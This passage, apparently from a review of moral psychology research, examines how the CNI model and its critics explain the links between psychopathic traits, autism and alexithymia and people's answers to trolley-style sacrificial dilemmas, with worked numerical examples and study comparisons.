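Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) stress in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that the three numbers describe patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them. A person with a high N tends both to refuse to cause direct harm and to step in to prevent it. That person may be thinking about a rule, feeling sorry for the student, or doing something else.

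### A worked example

Imagine two people, Anna and Ben. Anna has a C of 0.30, an N of 0.50 and an I of 0.50. Ben cares less about consequences (0.20) and far less about norms (0.10), and is slightly readier to act (an I of 0.45). For Anna, R is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.175. For Ben it is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.55, or 0.396. The formulas then give these chances of acting:

| Version | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
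| Sacrifice | 47.5% | 59.6% |
| Needless harm | 17.5% | 39.6% |
| Easy rescue | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| Costly rescue | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Ben's answers depend less on the consequences than Anna's do. He would kill the student to prevent stomach cramps 39.6% of the time, and replacing the cramps with a deadly virus raises that figure by only 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for Anna. If he cared about consequences as much as Anna does, he would kill the student to stop the virus even more often, 64.7% of the time. A researcher who asked only about the virus would call Ben the more utilitarian of the two.

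Low sensitivity to consequences makes people accept fewer sacrifices, while low sensitivity to norms makes them accept more. If psychopathy lowers both, the effects partly cancel out in a standard dilemma. This may be one reason Marshall and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.16.

The example also shows that process dissociation combines sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction in one score, D, which would be 0.75 for Anna and 0.51 for Ben. In terms of the CNI model, D equals N + (1 − N) × I, so a low score can reflect weak sensitivity to norms, readiness to act, or both.

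### What the model shows about psychopathy

In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng combined the psychopathy results from their own group's studies and those of other researchers. People with more psychopathic traits scored lower on all three measures:

| Measure | Average correlation with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to consequences (C) | −0.147 | −0.229 to −0.062 |
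| Sensitivity to moral norms (N) | −0.454 | −0.534 to −0.366 |
| General preference for inaction (I) | −0.163 | −0.213 to −0.113 |

In a random pair of people, the one with the higher psychopathy score will be less sensitive to norms about 65% of the time. The figure is only about 55% for consequences and for inaction. Psychopathy is linked far more strongly to low sensitivity to norms than to answers to standard dilemmas, as one would expect if those answers reflect a mix of several tendencies.

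The link with norms has also been the most consistent. The negative correlation with consequences did not replicate among Chinese university students, in a Polish online sample, or in several British and American samples from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The correlation with inaction also did not replicate in some samples.

N covers both refusing to harm and stepping in to help, so a low score means more than a willingness to hurt people. In the 2017 experiment with 198 people, high scorers on primary psychopathy had an N of 0.00, compared with 0.36 for low scorers. On average, the high scorers chose an action just as often whether it would kill someone or save someone. In the experiment with 184 people, the values were 0.12 for high scorers and 0.25 for low scorers, so an N of zero is not typical.

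Luke, Neumann and Gawronski studied which components of psychopathy account for weaker sensitivity to norms, using a sample of American Prolific workers. They divided psychopathy into four facets: interpersonal (lying and manipulation), affective (callousness and lack of remorse), lifestyle (impulsiveness and irresponsibility) and antisocial (delinquency and other conduct problems). The interpersonal and affective facets accounted for the weaker sensitivity, and the other two mattered less. This fits the idea that coldness weakens people's objection to harm. It is hard to reconcile with Hauser and colleagues' result for callous offenders, but that result was fragile. People with more empathic concern also tend to be more sensitive to norms.

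Sensitivity to norms also predicts answers to the standard dilemmas. Gawronski and colleagues calculated C, N and I from half of each person's answers and used them to predict answers to standard sacrifices in the other half. In eight such tests across four samples, N predicted the answers every time, C seven times and I four times. Together, the three measures explained between 16% and 27% of the differences between people.

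In a Polish sample of 702 people, sensitivity to consequences (C) mattered more for the switch case than for the footbridge case, and the reverse was true of sensitivity to moral norms (N). If psychopathy mainly lowers N, its link with sacrificial choices should be stronger for the footbridge case. Greene's theory makes the same prediction. Marshall and colleagues' estimates did not support it, but they were imprecise.

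### Do odd answers drive the results?

The model's main critics, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin, object to two of the versions, the needless harm and the easy rescue. In each, norms and consequences are supposed to favour the same answer, yet many people give the other one. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, call such answers "perverse" and argue that most come from people who have understood the case differently from the researchers.

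In the needless-harm version of a transplant dilemma, a surgeon can end the life support of a man who will probably never wake from a coma, and use his organs to spare five people serious lifelong health problems. A thoughtful person might well say yes. In the same version of a vaccine dilemma, the vaccine kills as many people as it saves, so the outcomes look equal rather than worse. Saving someone also often involves overruling somebody else. When the choice is whether to save the man in the coma, the surgeon has to report a colleague to the hospital director, and some people may think colleagues should not do this to each other.

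The model needs these odd answers to calculate I. Baron and Goodwin imagine a clear-cut choice between two cancer tests, one that a health provider can give to everyone and one that saves more lives but is available for only half the members. If half of people's answers follow the norm of equal treatment, half follow the number of lives, and nobody gives an odd answer, then C is 0.5 and N is 1, but I cannot be calculated because no answers are left for a general preference to explain.

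Odd answers can also change the estimates a good deal. Suppose a group accepts 60% of sacrifices and 40% of costly rescues, and gives odd answers 10% of the time in the other two versions. Its C is 0.50 and its N is 0.60. If a second group accepts the same shares of sacrifices and costly rescues but gives odd answers 20% of the time in the other two versions, its C is 0.40 and its N is 0.33. The second group seems to care less about consequences and much less about norms, which is the pattern found for psychopathy, but it may only have read the cases differently.

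To see whether this happens in practice, Baron and Goodwin re-analysed a study by Luke and Gawronski of 337 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave many more odd answers. At the top of the scale, people hardly distinguished between needless harms and easy rescues. Baron and Goodwin then measured how far each person favoured consequences over norms when the two conflicted. Psychopathy predicted this preference, with a coefficient of 0.11 (p = 0.001), but the coefficient fell to −0.01 once they controlled for odd answers.

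That result has two possible explanations. People with psychopathic traits may misread the cases more often but have otherwise ordinary moral priorities, or they may give odd answers because neither consequences nor norms matter much to them. Controlling for odd answers cannot show which explanation is right. Under the CNI model, the average rate of odd answers is exactly half of (1 − C)(1 − N), so holding that rate constant also holds constant how little a person cares about either consideration, which is what the two explanations disagree about.

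### The reply

Gawronski and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the criticism. They argue that participants need not agree with the researchers about which norm applies, as long as their answers change in the expected direction when the researchers change the norm or the consequences. The model adequately reproduced the observed rates of action in 21 of the 23 studies they had published with the original dilemmas. N was above zero in every study, except among the high scorers in the experiment with 198 people.

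They also checked the six original dilemmas separately and found that one was faulty. In it, a president decides whether to block a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas have threatened to behead. Changing the norm made no difference to people's answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Leaving this dilemma out did not weaken the psychopathy result. Without it, N was 0.33 for low scorers and 0.14 for high scorers in one experiment, and 0.45 and 0.00 in the other.

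This addresses the worry that one bad dilemma produced the findings, but not the worry about how participants interpreted the dilemmas. Baron and Goodwin point out that N will be above zero if most people read the cases as intended, even when a sizeable minority do not. If that minority contains more people with psychopathic traits, the comparison between groups will be misleading. A good overall fit for the CNI model does not rule this out. Baron and Goodwin built a rival model that attributes odd answers entirely to ambiguity, and it matched the answers of 77% of participants exactly, compared with 9% for the CNI model, although the CNI model had the smaller average squared error.

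### Does the order of the steps matter?

In the model, norms affect the answer only when consequences have not already determined it. The reverse order fits the data equally well, so the data cannot show which order is right. Gawronski and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with norms first. The conclusion about statistical significance stayed the same in 21 of 24 comparisons, and none of the differences changed direction.

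The order does affect how large the differences look. In the experiment with 198 people, N falls by 0.36 from low to high scorers and C falls by 0.14 when consequences come first. When norms come first, N falls by 0.27 and C by 0.23. High scorers were less sensitive to both norms and consequences in either order, but psychopathy seems to affect norms far more than consequences partly because of which order is used, and that choice is arbitrary.

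Liu and Liao avoid that choice with their CAN algorithm, which uses only sums and differences of the four rates of action. C is the average effect of making the action do more good than harm, calculated as the mean of p1 − p2 and p3 − p4. N is the average effect of having a norm prescribe the action instead of forbidding it, calculated as the mean of p3 − p1 and p4 − p2. A is the average rate of action across the four versions.

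Anna's C is still 0.30 and Ben's 0.20. Anna's N becomes 0.35 and Ben's 0.08, because the algorithm leaves out the CNI model's division by 1 − C. Anna's overall rate of action is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.54.

Liu and Liao applied this to data from four earlier papers, with 2,311 participants. In the American samples, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, although the correlation with consequences was only marginal in the smallest sample. In the Chinese survey of 869 students, those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, but the traits were not significantly linked to sensitivity to consequences. The survey had also found that these students made slightly more sacrificial choices, so psychopathic traits can be linked to sacrifice without any sign of a link to concern for outcomes.

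The findings on action were less consistent. People with more psychopathic traits acted more often overall in two of the four papers but not in the other two. They were also more likely to do nothing when both norms and consequences favored action. In the experiment with 198 people, high scorers did nothing in such cases 46% of the time, compared with 28% for low scorers.

Liu and Liao take this to contradict the CNI model's finding that psychopathy goes with a weaker preference for inaction, and they reject the I measure altogether. But they misread the model. It requires the rate of acting in needless harms and the rate of doing nothing in easy rescues to add up to (1 − C)(1 − N), the chance that neither consequences nor norms settle the answer, and they treat the sum as if it had to be 1. Both rates can therefore rise together when a person cares less about consequences or norms. The I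 measure is the share of these odd answers that consists of doing nothing, which was about 53% for the high scorers and 60% for the low scorers. The high scorers were slightly more willing to act, but mainly they were less responsive to the details of the case.

### Do norms and consequences count equally in all versions?

The CNI model uses one value of N for both norms that forbid an action and norms that prescribe one, and one value of C for all four versions of a dilemma. Psychologists call this assumption invariance. Baron and Goodwin doubt it, since the duty not to kill seems stronger than the duty to save. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates may be wrong even when the model appears to fit.

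Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the assumption in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, in two experiments with 486 and 1,040 people. Four rates of action are not enough to estimate separate values of C and N for each version, so the researchers let undecided participants skip a case. They also rewrote the dilemmas so that the harm was always a means to the benefit rather than a side effect. In the new vaccine dilemma, for instance, doctors must infect 100 people, all of whom will die, and use their blood to make a vaccine that saves either 500 lives or 100.

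The assumption failed in both experiments, as a model with separate values described the answers better than one with single values. In the first experiment, norms that prescribed an action had more influence than norms that forbade one, by 0.16 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27), which is the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin expected. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that when participants are asked whether to stop somebody's plan, they suspect something is wrong with it. Consequences had almost no influence in the costly rescue. To follow the consequences there, participants had to say that it was unacceptable to veto a harmful plan, and the double negative may have confused them.

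Gawronski and Ng reply in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the skip option may have caused the violations. Of the cases participants skipped, 74% were sacrifices or costly rescues, where norms and consequences conflict and the answers are most informative. Gawronski and Ng also find it implausible that people would treat failing to prevent a killing as worse than killing. These are reasons to doubt the size and direction of the violations, but they do not show that the assumption holds in the original task, where nobody can test it.

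The findings on psychopathy hardly changed. In the first experiment, primary psychopathy correlated at −0.44 with C, −0.67 with N and −0.70 with I when the researchers used single values, and all three correlations stayed negative when they allowed the values to differ. These correlations are much larger than the averages in *Beyond Trolleyology*, perhaps because Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer estimated each person's scores with a different statistical method. They also found that men were less sensitive to norms than women and had a weaker preference for inaction. Men's higher psychopathy scores accounted for both differences, which is further evidence that the link with psychopathy is not merely a sex difference.

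### Which conclusions survive?

None of these methods supports the idea that people with psychopathic traits make more sacrificial choices because they care more about saving lives. Their concern for consequences is lower than other people's in some samples and about the same in others. Their weaker response to norms is much better established. It appears in American, European and Chinese samples, whichever step comes first in the model, and with or without the assumption of invariance.

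Careless answering could still account for part of it. Most people score well below the middle of a psychopathy questionnaire, so someone who ticks boxes at random will usually score higher than average. That person will also ignore the details of the dilemmas, which lowers both C and N. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's first experiment, people with higher psychopathy scores finished the task faster, which fits this explanation. But that experiment excluded people who failed simple reading questions or took an unusually short or long time, and Gawronski's group also used attention checks. Inattention also doesn't easily explain why the callous and manipulative facets matter more than the impulsive one, since impulsive people are presumably the most likely to rush.

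Carelessness and misreading are a bigger problem for the claim that psychopathy reduces concern for consequences. That link is small and has appeared mostly among workers on Mechanical Turk. A modest number of people who misunderstood the cases or did not read them properly could produce a correlation of −0.147. The claim needs to be tested with dilemmas that state the numbers explicitly and in which the odd answers are rare.

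The evidence on readiness to act is weaker still. Inaction is the least reliable of the three measures. When people retook the test a month later, their inaction scores correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms. Baron and Goodwin also found almost no consistency in people's tendency to act across the four versions. A greater readiness to act may add a little to the sacrificial choices of people with psychopathic traits, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for them.

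All of these results come from students, online workers and other volunteers who filled in questionnaires. None of the psychopathy samples in *Beyond Trolleyology* consisted of offenders, so it is uncertain whether people with clinical psychopathy would show the same weak response to norms.

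## Do autistic people answer differently, and what part does alexithymia play?

Autistic adults answer the switch case much as other adults do. In the footbridge case, some studies found them more willing to push the man and others did not, but none was large enough to settle the question. The only study to include young children found a very large difference. Alexithymia might help explain why the findings conflict, because about half of autistic people have it and it seems to be associated with accepting more sacrifices. However, the main evidence that it plays this role in autism comes from 15 people.

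### The group comparisons

In *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment*, Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues (2012) found that autistic adults were more than twice as likely as other adults to say they would push the man. In *Intuitive Moral Reasoning in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Schaller, Biscaldi and colleagues (2019) gave five dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases, to people in Freiburg aged 14 to 61. They heard each story through headphones and had ten seconds to answer each question. Researchers at the University of Vienna used six personal and six impersonal dilemmas, so their result did not depend on the details of one story.

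In *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues (2025) asked for immediate answers to six dilemmas and for answers after 20 seconds of reflection. In *Development of Moral Judgments in Impersonal and Personal Dilemmas*, Labusch, Perea and colleagues (2022) gave the two standard cases to children and adolescents. The table lists the autistic group's figure first.

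| Study | Autistic group | Comparison group | Would push the man | Would divert the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleichgerrcht and colleagues | 36 adults (inferred) | 36 adults (inferred) | 36% against 14% | 78% against 72% |
| Schaller and colleagues | 36, aged 14 to 61 | 44, same age range | 14% against 5% | 42% against 42% |
| Vienna study | 15 adults | 16 adults | 12 points lower over six personal dilemmas, not significant | No significant difference over six impersonal dilemmas |
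| Rajerison and colleagues | 30 adults | 31 adults | No difference found | No difference found |
| Labusch and colleagues | 66, aged 6 to 18 | 61, same age range | 92% against 39% | 100% against 95% |

The group sizes in the first row are inferred from the percentages, all four of which give whole numbers of people if each group had 36 members. If so, 13 autistic adults and five others would push, and that difference of eight people is on the edge of statistical significance.

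The footbridge result from Freiburg was similar to the one in Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' earlier study, although it was not significant (p = 0.139). The odds of pushing were about 3.4 times as high in the autistic group as in the comparison group in Freiburg, and about 3.5 times as high in the earlier study. Only seven of the 80 people in Freiburg said they would push, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 19.

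The Vienna result is harder to reconcile with these two. The autistic adults there accepted fewer of the personal sacrifices than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found that autistic participants accepted the sacrifice more often, by 22 points, which is outside that interval. However, the Vienna figure is an average over six dilemmas and theirs comes from a single footbridge question, and the ends of an interval based on 31 people are not very reliable.

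Rajerison and colleagues found no difference between autistic and non-autistic people in footbridge decisions, even when they had to answer at once. This counts somewhat against the idea that autistic people rely on deliberate reasoning where others follow a gut reaction, since that difference should be clearest when nobody has time to think. But the study had only 61 participants, and a study that size would miss a gap between the groups as large as 36% versus 14% nearly half the time.

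The two groups made the same decisions but justified them differently, in the switch and footbridge cases and in two others. Comparing only yes or no answers can therefore miss differences in how people reached them.

### Emotional reactions and other dilemmas

The studies also differ on how strongly autistic people react to the dilemmas. In Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' study, autistic participants reported a weaker emotional reaction than the comparison group. The autistic participants in Freiburg reported less arousal in the switch case but not in the footbridge case. Those in Vienna reported more arousal in every type of scenario, including practical problems with no moral content.

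Some of this may be because the studies asked different questions. The Vienna researchers asked how arousing the scenario was, while Schaller and colleagues asked how people felt about their decision. Self-reports are also a doubtful measure in a group where many people have trouble identifying what they feel.

In their second experiment, Gleichgerrcht and colleagues found that the autistic adults who accepted the sacrifice were worse at working out other people's thoughts and intentions than those who did not. That points to a difference in cognitive empathy, whereas Greene's theory is about emotional reactions. Those who accepted the sacrifice may have done so because they found it harder to see the situation from the victim's side.

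Schaller and colleagues used stories about false beliefs to test a similar ability. The groups did equally well, and people's scores did not significantly predict their choice in the footbridge case (p = 0.053). But only seven people were willing to push, so the statistical test had little chance of finding a link.

The clearest differences in Freiburg came from dilemmas about close relationships. In one, 61% of the autistic participants said they would report a friend to the school principal over graffiti, compared with 39% of the others (p = 0.047). In another, 58% of the autistic participants and 77% of the others said they would burgle a pharmacy (p = 0.072), with a larger gap among the adolescents. Rajerison and colleagues also found a difference in immediate decisions about the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife.

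With so many comparisons, some would reach significance by chance. If the differences in Freiburg are real, they suggest that autistic people keep to rules more often when loyalty is a reason to break them. A general preference for the best outcome would not produce this pattern, because it would favour the burglary.

### Children and adolescents

Labusch and colleagues compared 66 autistic outpatients with 61 schoolchildren of similar age, sex and intelligence. About 85% of each group were boys, and every child had a verbal IQ of at least 80. After each decision, the children used pictograms to rate how appropriate it was and how calm they felt about it.

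The gap in the footbridge case (92% against 39%) depended on age. At age 6, nearly all the children in both groups would push the man. Willingness to push fell steeply between ages 8 and 12 in the non-autistic group, but began to fall only at about 14 in the autistic group. At 18, the autistic group was still more willing to push.

The researchers connect this with the hypothesis of enhanced rationality, that autistic people's decisions depend more on reasoning and less on biases. But nearly all the six-year-olds would push too, and superior reasoning is unlikely to explain their answers. The researchers' other suggestion, that moral judgement develops later in autistic children, fits the age pattern better. Confirming it would require following the same children as they grow up, but this study tested each child once.

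The figures for autistic children are also limited because only five of the 66 refused to push (61, or 92%, were willing). Both the decline after 14 and a reported link between social difficulties and willingness to push depend on those five children.

Some of the autistic children may have agreed out of habit. The group accepted the proposed action 95% of the time in a dilemma with no moral content, 100% of the time in the switch case and 92% of the time in the footbridge case. The study included no case in which nearly everyone ought to refuse, such as pushing the man to prevent a minor injury, so its results cannot distinguish considered approval from a general tendency to say yes.

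A comparison with the Freiburg adolescents, who were 14 to 17, also suggests that the procedure mattered. Only three of the 15 autistic adolescents (20%) would push the man, compared with two of the 22 non-autistic adolescents (9%). At least a quarter of Labusch and colleagues' autistic participants were 14 or older. Even if all five autistic participants who refused to push were in this older group, about 70% of the group would still have pushed. Age therefore cannot explain why the two studies differ so much. The studies also differ in the switch case, where only about 60% of the Freiburg adolescents, autistic or not, would divert the trolley, compared with almost everyone in Labusch and colleagues' study.

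On scales from 1 to 6, autistic children who would push the man rated the decision as more appropriate than non-autistic children who made the same choice (3.77 against 3.25), but felt less calm about it (2.88 against 3.42). These ratings do not suggest that the autistic children were indifferent to killing him. Labusch and colleagues see them as support for the empathy imbalance hypothesis, which holds that autistic people have weaker cognitive empathy and stronger affective empathy. However, the ratings compare 61 autistic children of all ages with only 24 non-autistic children, most of whom must have been young, since the older non-autistic children mostly refused to push. Part of the difference in calmness may therefore be due to age.

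### How alexithymia could hide a difference

Some researchers attribute the emotional difficulties of autistic people to alexithymia rather than to autism itself. Estimates of the share of people with alexithymia range from 40% to 65% among autistic people, compared with about 10% in the general population. Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding have proposed that alexithymia might affect empathy because people who have it do not form a clear conscious representation of their own emotional state, so they have no chance to connect that state with the signs of it in other people.

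Brain-imaging research gives this idea some support, because autism was no longer linked to a weaker response to other people's pain once researchers took alexithymia into account. But in large samples from the general population, autistic traits and alexithymia were each linked to unusual empathy, and autistic traits were the more important predictor. Alexithymia is therefore unlikely to fully explain unusual empathy in autism.

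The Vienna researchers thought that autism and alexithymia might affect answers to personal dilemmas in opposite ways. Autistic people often feel strong personal distress in demanding social situations, and someone distressed by the thought of pushing a man will want to avoid it. People with alexithymia tend to have less empathic concern, so the thought of the man's suffering should deter them less.

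The researchers assumed that empathic concern mostly benefits the one person, because the story singles him out as the person the decision-maker acts on, while the five workers stay in the background. Empathic concern might also favour the five, since they are in danger too.

To test these ideas, the researchers used path analysis. In this method, a researcher specifies which variables influence which others, estimates the strength of each connection, and checks how well the whole arrangement fits the data. Theirs had two main routes:

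- More autistic traits lead to more personal distress, which leads to fewer sacrificial choices.
- More alexithymia leads to less empathic concern, which leads to more sacrificial choices.

Each route describes the effect of one trait while holding the other constant. Because the two traits tend to occur together, a simple correlation between autistic traits and sacrificial choices would mix the effect of autism with that of alexithymia.

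All these connections were in the predicted direction among the 15 autistic participants, although the one from alexithymia to lower empathic concern was only marginally significant. The model, which also included medication and non-verbal reasoning, accounted for 69.5% of the variation in their answers to personal dilemmas. In a simpler regression that controlled for age, sex and depression, the standardised coefficient was −0.70 for autistic traits (p = 0.019) and 0.84 for alexithymia (p = 0.006). Seven of the 15 had clinical levels of alexithymia, compared with nobody in the comparison group. The researchers concluded that the groups answered similarly because the influences of autistic traits and alexithymia had cancelled out.

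### A numerical illustration

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that people with neither autism nor alexithymia accept 40% of personal sacrifices. Autism lowers that figure by 12 percentage points, and alexithymia raises it by 24. Autistic people without alexithymia will then accept 28% of the sacrifices, and autistic people with it will accept 52%. If nobody in the comparison group has alexithymia, the result depends on how many of the autistic participants do:

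| Autistic participants with alexithymia | Acceptance in the autistic group | Acceptance in the comparison group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.8% | 40% | −7.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 47.2% | 40% | +7.2 |

In the middle row, a researcher would find no difference between the groups, even though every autistic participant's chance of accepting a sacrifice differs from that of a comparison group member. The other two rows show how two studies could find differences in opposite directions and both be correct.

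The same arithmetic shows how much of the real disagreement between studies alexithymia could explain. If autism lowers acceptance by *a* points, alexithymia raises it by *b* points, and a share *s* of the autistic group has alexithymia, the difference between the groups is *s* × *b* − *a*. The difference was −12 points in Vienna, where *s* was 0.47, and +22 points in Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' study, a gap of 34 points.

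If 65% of Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' autistic participants had alexithymia, the top of the usual range, *b* would have to be 34 ÷ 0.18, or about 189 points, which is impossible. Even if all of them had it, *b* would have to be 64 points. So varying rates of alexithymia can explain only part of the conflict between these two studies. Chance and the choice of dilemmas probably explain much of the rest.

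### Weaknesses of the path analysis

The Vienna researchers describe their sample as small for such a complex model and warn that the estimates may be unstable. The sample was also too small to test formally whether distress and concern mediate the effects of the two traits.

Another problem is that when two traits are correlated, a regression can give them large, opposite coefficients even if each has only a fairly modest correlation with the outcome. Suppose that autistic traits correlate at −0.2 with sacrificial choices and alexithymia at 0.4, and that the two traits correlate at 0.6 with each other. A regression that includes both traits will then give coefficients of −0.69 for autistic traits and 0.81 for alexithymia, which are close to those the researchers reported. In a sample of 15, correlations with sacrificial choices of −0.2 and 0.4 often arise by chance.

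The analysis also compares autistic people with one another. It may show that those with more alexithymia accept more sacrifices, but it does not directly show why the autistic group had nearly the same average as the comparison group. Explaining that would require the same effects to hold in both groups, and the researchers did not fit the model to the comparison group because its scores on these traits varied too little.

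Researchers also disagree about the role of distress. The Vienna researchers assume that distress makes autistic people refuse to push. Labusch and colleagues suggest instead that autistic children escape an overwhelming feeling by reasoning less emotionally, which leads them to choose the sacrifice. Neither team varied participants' distress to see how their answers changed.

The findings on intelligence raise another doubt. Autistic participants who did better on a non-verbal reasoning test accepted fewer personal sacrifices (a correlation of −0.46), whereas better reasoners in the comparison group accepted more (0.39). The researchers suggest that the autistic participants used their reasoning ability to apply a learned rule against harming people. But they chose this test for the model because its correlation differed between the groups, so the idea came from the same data used to support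 it. Vocabulary scores correlated negatively with sacrificial choices in both groups (−0.74 in the autistic group and −0.52 in the comparison group).

### Other evidence about alexithymia

The link between alexithymia and accepting sacrifice is better supported in non-autistic people than in autistic people. Two of the Vienna researchers reported in 2014 that people with more alexithymia accepted more sacrifices in personal dilemmas, and that lower empathic concern for the victim accounted for the link.

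Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) found a reason to doubt it in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*. They compared 25 autistic adults with 22 others, after removing two people from the comparison group so that both groups had similar levels of alexithymia. The participants read 100 statements, such as "I could easily hurt you" and "I bought you a present", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to somebody. They also named the emotion each statement made them feel.

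The two groups found the statements about equally acceptable. Among the non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia were more tolerant of statements that cause fear, anger, sadness or disgust, and less approving of ones that cause happiness. The correlation between alexithymia and such unusual ratings was 0.72 among the non-autistic people and −0.05 among the autistic people. Being able to name the emotion also predicted ratings only among the non-autistic people. Brewer and colleagues suggest that autistic people rely less on their feelings in moral judgements, and may use learned social norms instead. If so, difficulty in identifying those feelings would make little difference to their judgements.

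The Vienna researchers' first reply is that rating a sentence involves much less emotion than deciding whether to kill someone. This is a fair point, and it means both studies could be right.

Their second reply is that alexithymia scores varied less among the autistic participants, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The standard deviation was indeed smaller, at 10 compared with 16 in the other group. But correcting for this difference lowers the expected correlation only from 0.72 to about 0.55. That is still above the 95% confidence interval for the autistic group, which runs from about −0.44 to 0.35, so the narrower range of scores is not enough to explain the result.

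The Freiburg study included the actual trolley cases, and alexithymia did not significantly predict the choice in either. Among its autistic participants, those with more autistic traits were less willing to divert the trolley (a correlation of −0.56). This resembles the first route in the Vienna model, in which autistic traits reduce willingness to sacrifice. But the Vienna model concerns personal dilemmas, and this correlation appeared in the switch case. Schaller and colleagues say no theory had predicted it.

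The alexithymia findings are harder to interpret because alexithymia overlaps with psychopathic traits. In the study of undergraduates mentioned earlier, alexithymia mediated the link between secondary psychopathy and weaker rejection of harm. In the study of 238 Turkish students that PsyPost reported, psychopathic traits instead mediated the link between alexithymia and sacrificial choices.

Questionnaires completed at about the same time cannot establish which order is right. Some people with high alexithymia scores may accept more sacrifices because they are also callous or impulsive. In that case the results would not apply to autistic people who have alexithymia without psychopathic traits. A study could check this by measuring autistic traits, alexithymia and psychopathic traits in the same people.

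### Autistic traits and concern for outcomes

The group comparisons used only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, which cannot separate concern for outcomes from a weak objection to harm. Two studies of autistic traits used methods that can separate them, and reached different conclusions.

Ng, Ong and Gawronski (2024), in *Empathy, Trait Autism and Alexithymia, and Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, applied the CNI model to the answers of 964 people. Those with more autistic traits were more concerned with outcomes and no less concerned with moral norms. People with weaker cognitive empathy tended to have more autistic traits and to make more sacrificial judgements, which agrees with Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' second experiment. Alexithymia predicted judgements even after the researchers controlled for cognitive and affective empathy. This suggests that alexithymia affects moral judgement in some way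 beyond reducing empathy, whereas in the Vienna model it does so through empathic concern.

If the finding about outcomes is correct, autistic and psychopathic traits can lead to the same answer for nearly opposite reasons. Psychopathic traits are mainly associated with a weaker response to moral norms, whereas people with autistic traits would accept more sacrifices because the number of lives saved matters more to them, even though they object to killing as much as anyone.

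The sample is far larger than in any of the group comparisons, but the result needs confirmation. Ng and colleagues presented it as a conference poster, and no full paper seems to have followed. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the link may be very small.

Clarkson, Jasper and colleagues (2023), in *Increased levels of autistic traits are associated with atypical moral judgments*, used 20 dilemmas that measure concern for outcomes and concern for norms separately. People with more autistic traits gave fewer answers that fitted utilitarian principles and fewer that fitted deontological ones. This contradicts Ng and colleagues, who found more concern for outcomes and no drop in concern for norms.

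Clarkson and colleagues suggest that people with autistic traits may follow moral considerations that belong to neither theory. Careless answering is another possible explanation, since it could create a false link with autistic traits just as it could with psychopathic traits. Checking participants' attention and recording the reasons they give for their answers would help distinguish these explanations.

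### Which autistic people took part

The group comparisons included only autistic people who could follow a written or spoken story and answer questions about it. Rajerison and colleagues tested people without intellectual disability, the Freiburg study required an IQ of at least 70, and the Vienna sample and its comparison group had similar intelligence scores. The results therefore do not apply to autistic people with intellectual disabilities or little speech.

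Women and girls were a minority in the samples whose sex ratio is known. They were 15% of Labusch and colleagues' autistic group, 35% of the 17 autistic people recruited in Vienna and 39% of the autistic group in Freiburg. The comparison groups had similar proportions, so sex is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. But no study had enough autistic women to show whether they answer differently from autistic men.

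Within these limits, the adult studies justify the conclusion that most autistic adults object to pushing the man, as other people do. In the table, 64% of Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' autistic participants and 86% of those in Freiburg refused. In Vienna, the autistic group's acceptance rate was 44 percentage points lower for personal sacrifices than for impersonal ones, compared with 30 points lower in the other group. Even if some autistic adults are more willing to push, these results are incompatible with a general indifference to harming people.

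Studies have not established whether autistic adults answer differently from other adults on average. A study would need about 57 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 36% versus 14%. To detect a difference half that size, it would need about 200 in each group, which is more than five times as many autistic people as any of the studies of adults included.

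## Which part of the emotional response to harm is weaker?

People with psychopathic traits respond less than others to norms about harming and helping, but this describes their answers without explaining them. Researchers have considered four main explanations. There is reasonable support for two of them, that these people feel less sympathy for the victim and that they are less reluctant to carry out a violent act. The third, that they lack bodily warning signals, did badly in a direct test, though the test was weak. The fourth is that good reasoning leads them to the sacrificial choice. It does so for some people, but there is little sign that it does for people with psychopathic traits.

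| Explanation | What it predicts about people with psychopathic traits |
|---|---|
| Less sympathy for the victim | Their low empathic concern accounts for their answers |
| Less act aversion | Violent actions bother them less, even when nobody can get hurt |
| Weaker bodily warnings | Their bodies react less while they consider a personal dilemma |
| More or better reasoning | The number of lives saved has more influence on their answers |

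More than one of these could be true of the same person.

### Sympathy for the victim

If sympathy stops people from pushing the man, those who feel less of it should be more willing to push. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested this online with three samples of 1,339, 896 and 513 volunteers. Each person responded to two dilemmas and completed a questionnaire with separate scores for empathic concern, personal distress, taking other people's point of view, and getting absorbed in fictional characters.

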